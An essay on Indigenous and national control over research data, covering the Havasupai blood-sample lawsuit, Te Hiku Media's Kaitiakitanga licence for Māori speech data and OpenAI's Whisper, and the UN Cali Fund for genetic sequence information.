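The search for a diabetes gene ended quickly. Markow reported in November 1991 that members of the tribe were too genetically similar for the study to link the disease to their genes. Such studies look for variants that are more common in sick people than in healthy ones, which is hard if nearly everyone has the same variants.

The samples were still useful for other questions. Drabiak-Syed counts 23 papers and dissertations based on them, 15 of which dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or migration. Markow sent samples to Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco, and a Roche laboratory. Some samples went to other researchers with identifiers attached, and at least one doctoral student could consult the books that matched codes to donors. Zuerlein also said Markow had asked him to look for schizophrenia in the village clinic's records.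 He went through more than 100 files at night, without the tribe's permission, and found nothing unusual. Markow denied asking him to do this.

In March 2003 Martin told Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at ASU, that a doctoral student was about to defend a dissertation based on her tribe's blood. She attended the defense, heard that her ancestors had come from Asia, and asked the doctoral student whether he had the tribe's permission. He said that he didn't, as far as he knew. In May the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from its reservation. The university then agreed to an outside investigation by Stephen Hart, a Phoenix lawyer.

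Much of the public account comes from Hart's report, which the Court of Appeals also relied on. As is usual at that stage of a case, the court read the facts in the donors' favour. The science writer Ricki Lewis disputed this account in 2013, arguing that the wrongs "never happened", partly because she could find no paper by Markow on the genetics of schizophrenia in the Havasupai. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* replied that Lewis had not quoted any member of the tribe. The lack of a paper also does not prove that there was no research. Markow had the grant, and the *New Times* found records of more than five years of work on schizophrenia.

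### The lawsuits and the settlement

Tilousi and 51 other members sued in February 2004, and the tribe sued separately in March. The tribe had offered to settle for $50 million and the individuals for $10 million.

A federal judge dismissed the individual donors' claim about informed consent in 2005. The judge applied an ordinary rule about physical contact, under which consent is valid if the person understands what the contact will be, even if someone obtained that consent by fraud. The donors knew that a needle would go into their arms, so their consent was valid. Federal research regulations require scientists to explain the purpose of a study, but the judge held that donors could not sue under them. The privacy claims failed because the donors had given the blood voluntarily. Drabiak-Syed objects that the donors had agreed to a project and not just to a needle. That seems right, since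 agreeing to one use of the blood doesn't mean agreeing to every other use.

Claims for negligence and emotional distress survived and went back to a state court, which threw them out because the plaintiffs' letters before the suit had not justified the sums or had not reached every defendant. The Court of Appeals reversed this in November 2008. The two sides settled in April 2010, before any trial. ASU's governing board agreed to:

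- pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, or about $17,000 each;
- return the remaining blood and the research documents based on it;
- end approval for any research using the samples;
- list every institution that had received them;
- work with the tribe for five years on projects such as a high school, nursing care and tourism.

The board said it wanted to "remedy the wrong that was done", according to a *New York Times* report that History News Network reprinted as *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA*. By then 32 of the donors had died, and the tribe wanted to bury their blood. The tribe now celebrates the outcome every year on Blood Victory Day, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *'Blood Victory' In Medical Research Dispute* (2014).

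The university could return the blood but could not withdraw what others had already read in the papers. The settlement also set no legal precedent. Mello and Wolf (2010) point out in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that it left open what counts as adequate consent when scientists store samples for future and possibly unrelated studies.

### Why removing names would not have been enough

The researchers promised that no names would appear on the tubes, but at least two laboratories received tubes with names on them. Keeping the promise would still not have met the tribe's main objections, which concerned its collective privacy and its beliefs.

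In a grant application, Markow put the rate of schizophrenia among the Havasupai at 7%, seven times the usual rate. In a tribe of 650, that would be about 45 people. Officials of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that runs clinics for tribes, told the *New Times* they knew of no study behind the figure. Bill Freeman, a former research director at the agency, said nobody wants to belong to the "crazy tribe". True or false, the figure describes the Havasupai as a people, as does a finding of inbreeding.

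Researchers could also have removed the tribe's name. The 2011 article *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* notes that a group can be harmed when its name stays with the samples. Calling the Havasupai "an isolated community" would have reduced the stigma, although few communities in Arizona fit that description. It would have helped less with the migration research, which was about the origin of a particular people.

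The Havasupai believe that they originated in the Grand Canyon. The *New Times* compared the migration study to asking Christians in Nazareth for blood for diabetes research and then using it to suggest that Jesus never existed. The belief also underlies the tribe's claims to its traditional lands, according to *Why the Navajo Nation Banned Genetic Research*. The study seems unlikely to threaten those claims legally, since Congress returned nearly 200,000 acres to the tribe in 1975 and evidence of a migration thousands of years ago would not undo that. But the government had confined the Havasupai to 518 acres in 1882, so it is easy to see why they would resent scientists using Havasupai blood to argue that the tribe came from somewhere else.

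Ken Iserson, who directed a bioethics programme at the University of Arizona, compared the complaint to the Scopes trial, the 1925 prosecution of a Tennessee teacher for teaching evolution. He thought a study shouldn't change anyone's faith. Roland Manakaja, a member of the tribe, answered that his beliefs hadn't changed and that the wrong was using his blood without permission. This is a good reply, because scientists can study how people first settled the Americas using bones, tools and the DNA of willing donors, and Manakaja was not asking them to stop.

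The donors' lawyers also described a more practical harm, writing in 2003 that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the clinic or give blood for a diagnosis. If so, research that began as an effort to help with diabetes made people less likely to get treatment for it.

### The case for reusing samples

Markow argued in her defence that the form gave her and ASU permission to study any disease or behavioural problem among the Havasupai. Iserson thought the form was fine and doubted that a whole tribe could be too vulnerable to understand what it was signing. He had a point, because it would be insulting to treat every Havasupai adult as incapable of consent. The stronger complaint is that the researchers described narrower research than the form allowed, and people reasonably believed them.

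Reuse also saves money. ASU reportedly set aside $240,000 for three years of diabetes research, and the easiest way to reach Supai without a helicopter is an eight-mile trail. Blood already in a freezer costs much less to use, and it may help answer questions that nobody could have listed on a consent form. Michael Cook, writing for the bioethics site BioEdge, asked why blood given for research on Alzheimer's disease shouldn't be used to study a related condition. In another case, *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital*, a federal court in Florida feared that donors might gain "dead hand" control over research long after giving their samples.

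These arguments are strong for a collection from half a million strangers, many of whom have moved or died, but weak in this case. Ancient migration is not a condition related to diabetes, and the researchers could have asked one council, with which Martin had been in contact for decades.

A harder objection to answer is that a group veto can stop individuals who want to take part. In 2002, the Navajo Nation passed a moratorium on genetic research within its boundaries. The moratorium came a year before Tilousi's discovery and had other causes, though people often mention it together with the Havasupai case. It was still in place in July 2024, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024), which warns that members may miss out on treatments fitted to their genes. *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo people, puts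 Indigenous people at less than 0.05% of participants in genetic studies worldwide. A Navajo patient with a rare inherited disease may therefore be worse off because of a decision she opposed.

Defenders of tribal authority can reply that tribes are governments, which bind dissenting members in many other matters, and that a person who gives DNA also reveals something about relatives who refused. These points justify some control but perhaps not a complete ban. A narrower veto could cover only studies that report findings about the tribe as a group. A Navajo woman could then join a national study of heart disease that doesn't record her tribe, while a study of "Navajo genes" would still need approval. Bans can also change. Lammert's *Photo Highlights* describes a 2025 summit of scientists, students and Indigenous leaders on the future of genetic research in Native communities.

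### Three rules applied to the later studies

Suppose a scientist in 1995 wants to use the Havasupai material for the three kinds of later research. Whether the scientist may do so depends on which rule applies.

| Study | Broad consent, using the 1990 form | US exemption for de-identified samples | Tribal approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schizophrenia | Allowed for donors who signed | Not allowed, because it was a purpose of the collection | Only after a new vote |
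| Inbreeding | Allowed only if the aim is to explain a disorder | Allowed if the scientist can't identify donors | Only after a new vote |
| Migration | Not allowed on a natural reading | Allowed if the scientist can't identify donors | Only after a new vote |

**Broad consent** means agreeing in advance to a range of future research. The consent form's wording covers schizophrenia, which is a behavioural or medical disorder, at least for the people who signed, but not for donors who gave oral consent to a diabetes study. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* reads the form as wide enough for the additional studies in general, but research on migration from Asia does not study the causes of a disorder. One could argue that anything learned about a population's genes may someday help to explain diabetes, but then the form would exclude almost nothing.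 A form that permitted "any future research" would allow all three studies, so donors' protection depends on whoever drafts the form.

Some research is exempt from the federal rules on human subjects, so the scientist needs no further consent under them. Guidance from 2008, summarised by Drabiak-Syed, sets two conditions for the exemption: nobody collected the samples specifically for the current project, and the scientist cannot easily find out who the donors are. Markow had her schizophrenia grant before the first blood draw, so her study fails the first condition. According to Bommersbach in *Havasupai Blood Samples*, the inbreeding research used handprints. A handprint can identify someone, so that study might fail the second condition.

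The 2003 dissertation on migration would also have failed the second condition, because the student had access to the code books. If Markow had locked them away, the exemption would have covered the dissertation, and the student could have reached the same conclusion about the same people without asking any of them. The exemption limits individuals' exposure and makes sharing easier, but it gives the group no say. European law has a similar weakness. Siri and Axelsson (2026), in *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations*, find that the General Data Protection Regulation does little to protect the collective rights of Indigenous peoples.

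Requiring **tribal approval** would have stopped all three studies until the council voted again, because the council had approved only diabetes research. The council would probably have refused the migration study. Freeman said that tribes rarely agree to research on mental health, but the council might have accepted a schizophrenia study that didn't publish the tribe's name. Each donor would still have had to consent, because a council's approval doesn't oblige anyone to give blood.

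### What changed afterwards

The case had less effect on laboratories than its fame suggests. Nanibaa' Garrison (2013) interviewed geneticists and the heads of research ethics boards at US institutions for *Genomic Justice for Native Americans*. They had become more aware of Indigenous concerns, but most saw no direct effect on their own work. The others described protecting themselves by using broader consent forms or avoiding research with Indigenous communities. Both responses reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but broader forms give donors less control over their samples, and avoiding these communities excludes them from the research.

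Tribes have done more. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* describes how they use their own laws and research reviews to control genomic data. The Cherokee Nation's *Institutional Review Board*, for example, is a tribal ethics board. It is less clear who should approve research on Native people who live in cities, outside tribal land. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Spicer, 2026) reports on a meeting of 36 people about this question. Participants raised solidarity as a reason for tribes to review such research too. Tribal review would extend protection to Native people in Phoenix or Denver, but it would also let tribes block research on them.

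First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998. Under them, a First Nation collectively owns the information about its people, controls research from the first question to publication, and can see its data wherever they are. It also physically holds the data, which goes further than the CARE principles require. The Havasupai case shows why possession matters, because ASU had the blood, and almost a year after the tribe first asked about it, the tribe's lawyers wrote that they still did not know where all of it was.

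The Native BioData Consortium (NativeBio), a US nonprofit, follows a similar idea. It stores data for Indigenous health research and trains young Native scientists in AI and informatics. Its directors were due to present a new tribal data repository in September 2026, according to the Collaboratory for Indigenous Data Governance's *Webinar* (2026). With such a repository, a tribe doesn't have to rely on a university to keep its promises, but someone has to pay for the storage and staff.

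The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, has moved partway towards tribal control. NIH's *Tribal Consultation Report* (2025) records a formal consultation that began in October 2024. NIH (2025) announced in September 2025 that tribes may ask for the return of de-identified samples from their people. A tribe can take the samples back, send them to an institution that it chooses or NIH finds, leave them with NIH on agreed terms, or have NIH dispose of them in a culturally sensitive way. NIH now accepts that a tribe can have a claim to blood that no longer has a name on it, a claim that the exemption for de-identified samples does not recognise.

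The policy has large gaps, however. It depends on funding and covers only samples that NIH holds or that others hold for it. NIH only encourages other researchers to do the same, so the policy would not cover blood that a university holds for itself, as with the Havasupai samples. It also applies to physical material such as blood and tissue, so returning a sample doesn't remove its DNA sequence from a database.

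NIH has been slower to settle the rules for data. Its Tribal Health Research Office was developing a policy on Indigenous data sovereignty in September 2024, according to the National Indian Health Board's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Meeting and NIH TAC Meeting*, and was still holding a listening session on it in August 2025. The training provider CITI Program reports that NIH also drafted new rules on access to sensitive research data, including genomes, and took public comments until March 18, 2026.

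## Māori speech recordings and the licence that restricts their use

The Havasupai learned what scientists had done with their blood only years after giving it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, tried to settle in advance how others could use its recordings. It has a large archive in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and has built software that transcribes Māori speech. Its licence allows others to use the data and software only for purposes the broadcaster accepts. In 2022 the American company OpenAI released Whisper, free software that transcribes speech, including Māori, and was trained on audio from the web.

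### The decline of the language and the archive

Britain claimed New Zealand in 1840, and an 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English. Schools shamed and even beat pupils who spoke te reo, the Māori language. According to Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, partly because people moved to the cities. Campaigners began to reverse the decline in the 1970s. Te reo became an official language in 1987, and three years later the government began to fund tribal radio stations.

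Te Hiku Media dates from 1990 and belongs to five tribes. It interviewed elders on air, and its staff made tape recordings at community meetings. NVIDIA, whose chips Te Hiku uses, reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that the archive holds about 1,000 hours of native speakers. Some of these speakers were born in the late nineteenth century.

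In 2013 the elders agreed that the recordings should go online, which mattered because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region. Te Hiku built its own website because it did not want to use YouTube or Facebook. Te Hiku's history of the project, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), points out that Google's terms let the company make new works from whatever people upload, which could include training a model and selling the result.

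A few years later, companies such as Duolingo, which makes language-learning apps, began working with Māori speakers to get recordings. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, objected that the data would go to "the very people that beat that language out of our mouths". Duolingo had no part in those beatings, but it's easy to see why people whose grandparents were beaten for speaking a language would resent paying a foreign company to learn it.

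### Training a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser learns from recordings matched with text. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper does this. Software cuts the audio into 30-second pieces and measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. From these measurements, the model predicts the transcript one word or part of a word at a time. The training program compares each prediction with the real transcript and adjusts the model to make the correct text a little more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can transcribe speech it wasn't trained on.

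Te Hiku had many recordings but few transcripts. Few people knew te reo well enough to transcribe the elders, which was why Te Hiku wanted a speech recogniser. Many learners could read te reo aloud, however, so Te Hiku wrote sentences that covered the sounds of the language and asked people to record them. It offered $5,000 to the community group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. She said Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings, which the speakers would still own.

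The Pulitzer Center gives the accuracy of the first model as 86%. Researchers usually report the word error rate instead. If someone says ten words and the software gets one wrong, omits one and adds one, the rate is 30%. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. A starting rate of 27% doesn't fit well with an accuracy of 86%, so the two figures probably come from different tests. NVIDIA gives later accuracies of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

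*Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes Te Taumata, the test set Te Hiku uses to measure its models. It has 37 speakers and about 89,000 words, mostly from interviews and meetings. Te Hiku cares most about the part with four native speakers born before 1930, because it wants its software to encourage the way they spoke. When a new model did better on these speakers and slightly worse on younger and bilingual ones, the team accepted the loss.

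Language specialists can also reject a model with a lower error rate. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", though they still write "wh". Te Hiku held back one new model that made fewer errors overall because it sometimes wrote "haka mua" for "whakamua" (forward), which is gibberish. The team suspected that 930 added hours of English had strengthened the link between the "h" sound and the letter "h". It fixed this by adding about 90 hours of recordings with regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages.

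Te Hiku doesn't release the Te Taumata test, so outsiders can't check the 10% figure. Besides control, Te Hiku has a decent reason to withhold it, because developers could train on a public test and then score well without improving their systems. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the dialect of the far north.

### What the Kaitiakitanga licence allows

Kaitiakitanga means guardianship. A kaitiaki, or guardian, has to look after a thing for the people it came from, including those not yet born, whereas an owner can normally sell it, destroy it or refuse to share it without giving a reason. Te Hiku therefore says it doesn't own the recordings. Under its licence, it must manage the data by tikanga (Māori customs and protocols), and any benefit must go back to the source of the data. These requirements are close to those of the CARE principles.

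Te Hiku has written several versions of the licence for its different products. Outside developers mostly use the Papa Reo API, which converts audio to text, and never receive the model or the recordings behind it. They must sign a binding agreement that, according to Kukutai (2024) in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, prohibits surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. People who upload their own recordings to Kaituhi, the transcription service, remain the guardians of those recordings, according to Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*. Rongo, a pronunciation app, keeps recordings on the user's phone unless the user decides to share them, in which case Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the shared recordings.

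Te Hiku decides on requests for data in line with tikanga and under the guidance of the five tribes. It gives priority to enquiries about the licence from Indigenous communities. Jones said that Te Hiku had let some data scientists go because they "just want access to our data". The licence is a "work in progress". Te Hiku can change it to respond to new technology, but this makes it harder for a company to plan a product around the terms.

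Common Voice, a Mozilla project that collects recordings from volunteers in many languages, has instead released its recordings under CC0, so anyone could download them for any purpose. Suppose a Māori firm wants Te Hiku's 310 hours of recordings for a learners' app, a phone maker wants them for a voice assistant, and a security company wants them for monitoring calls. All three could start the same day under Common Voice's terms. Under Te Hiku's licence, the Māori firm would have a good chance of getting access, the phone maker would have to negotiate over what it would give back, and the security company would be refused.

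Mozilla has since moved towards Te Hiku's approach. In 2021 it began exploring a licence that would give communities more control. Its Data Collective platform now lets communities choose their own terms, and hosts the African datasets under the NOODL licence. The Esethu licence for isiXhosa speech also draws on Te Hiku's licence.

### Whisper's Māori data

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that it found on the web with transcripts. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that this included 1,381 hours of Māori. That is more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its campaign. The figure may be too high because OpenAI used software to identify the languages. Radford and colleagues found that most of the audio labelled as Welsh in the translation part of their data was English.

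Whisper transcribed Māori poorly. The largest model in the first release had a word error rate of 45.7% on the Māori part of FLEURS, a public test in about a hundred languages. An improved version a few months later had a rate of 38.5% for Māori, compared with 4.2% for English. OpenAI said its next large model, released in November 2023, made 10 to 20% fewer errors across a wide range of languages. If the improvement for Māori was typical, its error rate would have been between 31% and 35%.

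These figures aren't comparable with Te Hiku's 10%, which comes from a different test. Duncan and colleagues also found serious faults in FLEURS. It seems to have only four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounce the language badly, and its sentences were translated from Wikipedia with beginners' mistakes. In the sentence about heavy traffic, for example, the word for "heavy" is one that describes weight or emotion. Speakers sometimes misread the sentences, so software that transcribed exactly what they said would be marked wrong. Te Hiku's models got worse on FLEURS as they got better at transcribing elderly native speakers. These faults probably explain part of the gap between Whisper's Māori and English scores, but it's unclear how much.

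OpenAI released the model itself, so anyone can train it further. *Whisper Small Maori* is one of the smaller versions, trained further on the public FLEURS recordings. Its error rate was 30.5%, compared with the 59.5% that OpenAI had reported for that size. The test probably included voices from the training data, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

According to Best of AI's summary of the Te Hiku blog post *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Te Hiku's staff got much better results from Whisper after training it further on their own data. They still refused to use it in a product, so their objection isn't just that Whisper is bad at Māori.

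In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) object by asking where the developers got Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make something new from it and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI has not published the dataset, so Mahelona and colleagues can't tell whether it includes Te Hiku's own broadcasts.

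The same questions came up on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In mmitchell's post, *Māori language governance & removal*, a user asked for a version of Whisper trained without Māori. Another user replied that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain the model. Whisper picks a language before it transcribes anything, so he suggested, as a workaround, setting the probability of Māori to zero at that step. This would stop the model from writing Māori, but the model would keep everything it had learned from the recordings, and other people's copies would be unaffected. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, answered that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data were and how OpenAI had obtained them, and did not want access to them.

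Mahelona was asking for disclosure rather than openness. OpenAI gave away the model but kept its sources private, while Te Hiku explains where its recordings came from but does not give away the recordings or the models.

### Why copyright gives little protection

Copyright protects particular works and recordings, but nobody owns the words, grammar or sounds of a language. A model that has learned how Māori speakers pronounce "whakarongo" (listen) might not reproduce any recording. Copyright in a recording also normally belongs to whoever made it, so a broadcaster or university may hold the rights to a recording of an elder's voice while the tribe holds none. New Zealand has protected sound recordings for 50 years, so copyright in an interview recorded and broadcast in 1970 expired at the end of 2020, whereas kaitiakitanga (guardianship) has no end date. Even a right to opt out of web mining,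 which European law gives to copyright owners, would belong to the owner of each recording and not to Māori as a people.

Other areas of law don't help much more. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, upholds Māori authority over their treasures, and New Zealand law recognises the language as one of them. But Kukutai notes that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Trade mark law takes some account of a group's interests. IPONZ, the national intellectual property office, counts te reo as part of traditional Māori knowledge in its guidance and warns that a trade mark using Māori elements may be offensive to Māori. This could affect a company that wants to register a Māori brand name, but trade mark law doesn't cover training a model.

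Te Hiku therefore relies on contracts and on keeping the data on its own machines. If a customer signs the agreement and then uses the interface to build a rival dataset, Te Hiku can cut off access and sue. A company that records Māori radio broadcasts has signed no such agreement, so the licence mostly binds people who already respect it enough to ask for access.

### Arguments for and against restriction

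The best argument for the licence is that some of the 2,500 contributors might not have donated their recordings if Duolingo had been free to take them. People gave their voices to an organisation they trusted, and Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist on the project, thought that only a Māori organisation could have collected the recordings. One campaign can't prove that the licence made a difference, and Common Voice has persuaded many people to donate without any such promise. But a comparison of open and restricted data will miss this effect if it assumes the amount of data is fixed.

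Restricting the data has also kept skilled work in Kaitaia, a poor rural town. Nine of the eleven people on the data science project in 2024 were Indigenous. Te Hiku has shared its work with related peoples. A researcher in the Cook Islands built on the Māori data and reached about 70% accuracy in a Cook Islands language with only tens of hours of new recordings.

The licence also disadvantages Māori speakers. About 190,000 people can hold a conversation in te reo, and most of them use phones and computers made by large foreign companies. Every time a device fails to recognise their speech, they have a reason to switch to English. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, said that having good speech software on a website isn't the same as having it on everyone's phone. Withholding good recordings also doesn't stop companies from offering Māori, because *Whisper* and its successors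 can be trained on whatever is on the web, including the bad grammar that Te Hiku complains about. Jones accepts that Te Hiku will eventually have to work with large technology companies, and says that the licence exists partly to set the terms.

Public money strengthens the case for openness. In 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for Papa Reo, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*, and taxpayers might expect to use the results. Te Hiku also relies on free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA while keeping its own models closed. Like Okorie and Omino, Te Hiku answers that open release would mainly help companies with more resources. Public funding also doesn't obviously entitle everyone else to the recordings, because the state was paying to restore a language it had spent more than a century driving out of schools.

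It is harder to say who should decide. Te Hiku's authority over its own archive is clear, because the local tribes approved the project and the speakers knew the terms. But its complaint about Whisper also covers speech by Māori from other regions, who never asked Te Hiku to represent them. Some teachers who put captioned lessons on YouTube to spread the language might be delighted if software learned from them, while others might be appalled. OpenAI can fairly be criticised for not asking them, but no single body could have consented for them all.

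### Developments up to 2026

At least one organisation besides Te Hiku has adopted the licence, although Pulitzer Center reported in April 2022 that none had used it. A New Zealand government lab made it the default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Te Hiku has had to accept similar limits itself. The public broadcaster RNZ has announced terms for Te Hiku's access to recordings that rule out any rebroadcast or reuse beyond what the parties have agreed.

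Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has built a synthetic Māori voice and decided not to release it. *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports that he is talking to three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, about replacing the university as its guardians. Shared guardianship would prevent one organisation from deciding for all Māori, but a company that wanted the voice would need the agreement of all three tribes. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated computers to run the voice for one year.

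Other products already include the Māori language. *AI and te ao Māori*, a post on a Māori events site, describes an American pocket device that offers voice translation in many languages, including te reo Māori. The writer worried that such services would keep appearing without Māori involvement. In June 2026, Māori experts warned of a new digital colonisation, as Husband (2026) reported in *Digital Colonisation 2.0*. In August, Tukaki (2026) reported in *Māori-Led AI* on a new partnership that aims to base AI on tikanga.

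New Zealand policy has been slower. *Māori Rights Must Shape AI Future, Says Dayle Takitimu* (Tukaki, 2026) covered a call in August for AI policy to respect the Treaty and Māori data rights. *AI ON OUR TERMS* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that the following month the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised an Office of AI, an online safety regulator and protections for artists and creators if it won the 2026 election. Protections for creators could help a Māori singer whose songs end up in a training set, but they would do less for the speakers of a language unless the law also recognised a right that belongs to the group.

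Te Hiku has a more immediate funding problem. The government's seven years of funding for Papa Reo began in 2020, so it will run out around the end of 2026 unless it is renewed.

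## Public genetic databases and payment to the countries of origin

Te Hiku can refuse a request for its recordings because it keeps them on its own machines. A country loses this control over the genes of its plants, animals and microbes once a scientist posts their sequences in a public database, where anyone can download them without asking or paying. In February 2025 the United Nations opened the Cali Fund, which invites companies that profit from such data to contribute to conservation, mainly in developing countries. Companies that don't contribute can still use the data for free. By October 2026 three companies had paid a total of $7,085.

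### Sequences, databases and their users

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A sequencing machine reads the order of the units in a sample and stores it as text. A typical bacterial gene is about 1,000 letters long. Diplomats call such text digital sequence information (DSI), although governments have never agreed on a definition. DNA sequences clearly count as DSI, but governments disagree about whether the sequences and shapes of proteins do.

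Someone who has a gene's sequence often doesn't need the organism it came from. Suppose a microbe in a Kenyan soda lake makes an enzyme that removes stains in hot water. A detergent company can copy the gene's sequence from a database, order synthetic DNA with that sequence, put it into bacteria and produce the enzyme in a tank, without going to Kenya.

Scientists deposit most published sequences in three databases that exchange new records every day: GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive in Britain and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. Anyone can access the records without logging in, and depositors can't restrict how others use them. Many journals require authors to deposit new sequences before publication.

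This openness can save a lot of time. A team under the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, without a sample of the virus. In more routine work, a biologist who finds an unfamiliar gene in a wheat fungus can search for similar genes, and if one of them makes a toxin in another fungus, the new gene may do the same. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) reports that pharmaceutical, biotechnology and cosmetics firms also use the databases for free, and that many of them profit from the resulting products.

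AI developers need large numbers of genetic sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, compares each protein with its relatives in many species. If two units of the protein chain tend to change together from one species to the next, they probably touch in the folded protein, and enough of these pairs reveal the shape. In 2025 the Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2, a model that can write new DNA, trained on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. Removing one country's frogs or fungi from so much training data would probably change the model very little, so it is hard to say what share of a resulting product that country should get.

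### The Nagoya Protocol and an Ebola drug

Countries have long complained that outsiders took their species and kept the profits. In 1876 the Englishman Henry Wickham shipped about 70,000 rubber seeds out of Brazil, and Asian plantations grown from those seeds later ruined the Brazilian rubber trade. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) recognised each state's authority over its genetic resources. The United States is not among the Convention's 196 members.

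The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary agreement in force since 2014, sets the rules for physical samples. Suppose a French cosmetics company wants a root from Madagascar. It must get Madagascar's consent before collecting the root and sign a contract on sharing the benefits, which may be royalties, training or joint research. If an Indigenous community has rights over the plant, the community must agree too. The rules do not cover human samples, such as the Havasupai blood.

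The company can avoid all this if somebody has already published the sequence it needs. Because the company then takes nothing out of Madagascar, many governments think the Protocol doesn't apply, though others disagree. About twenty countries have adopted their own rules on sharing the benefits from sequences, according to *The Cali Fund*, an article from Inf'OGM, a French news site that is critical of genetic engineering.

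A drug for Ebola is a well-documented example. In 2014 the Bernhard Nocht Institute in Hamburg obtained a strain of the virus from a patient in Guinea, and its genetic sequence went into GenBank. Edward Hammond reported in 2019 for Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, that anyone who wanted the virus itself had to agree to share benefits with Guinea. Regeneron, an American company, used the published sequence instead. It injected DNA for the virus's surface protein into mice that make human antibodies, and chose three of the antibodies for the drug.

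Researchers tested the drug, Inmazeb, in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. About a third of the patients who received it died, compared with about half of those who received an older drug. In 2020 the US government agreed to buy doses for about $345 million. Guinea had no contract with Regeneron, so it had no claim to money or doses.

It is hard to blame Regeneron for using data that anyone could use. Negotiations during an epidemic could have led to more deaths, mostly among Africans. Guinea would also have had little bargaining power, because the sequences of older Ebola strains from elsewhere had been public for years. But a country that suffered the outbreak and supplied the virus has a reasonable claim to something in return, and a guaranteed supply of the drug might have mattered more to Guineans than royalties.

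### What companies should pay

In 2022 the members of the Convention agreed to set up a multilateral mechanism, a single arrangement for everybody instead of a separate contract for each sequence. That decision did not define DSI, as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog points out. The members adopted the details in November 2024 at a conference in Cali, Colombia, in decision 16/2, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (CBD, 2024). India obtained amendments in the last hours. Ramakrishnan writes in *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (2024) that these changes helped developing countries preserve their sovereign rights over genetic resources.

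The decision covers sectors that are likely to rely on sequences, including pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, plant and animal breeding, and AI. According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report*, a company in these sectors should contribute if its averages over the previous three years exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1% of the company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue.

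Consider three invented companies. The biotechnology firm has assets of $200 million, so it exceeds two thresholds even though it makes a loss.

| Company | Revenue | Profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug maker | $2 billion | $400 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Seed company | $2 billion | $100 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Biotechnology firm | $80 million | loss of $40 million | nothing | $80,000 |

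The two rates give the same amount when profit is 10% of revenue. If companies can choose, the drug maker will presumably pay on revenue, the seed company will pay on profit, and the biotechnology firm will pay nothing.

Half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, in rich or poor countries, for needs that they identify themselves. The other half should support conservation in developing countries. According to the CBD's *What has been done on digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the committee that oversees the fund has fifteen seats for governments and six for Indigenous peoples and local communities. Companies, scientists and civil society groups have two observers each.

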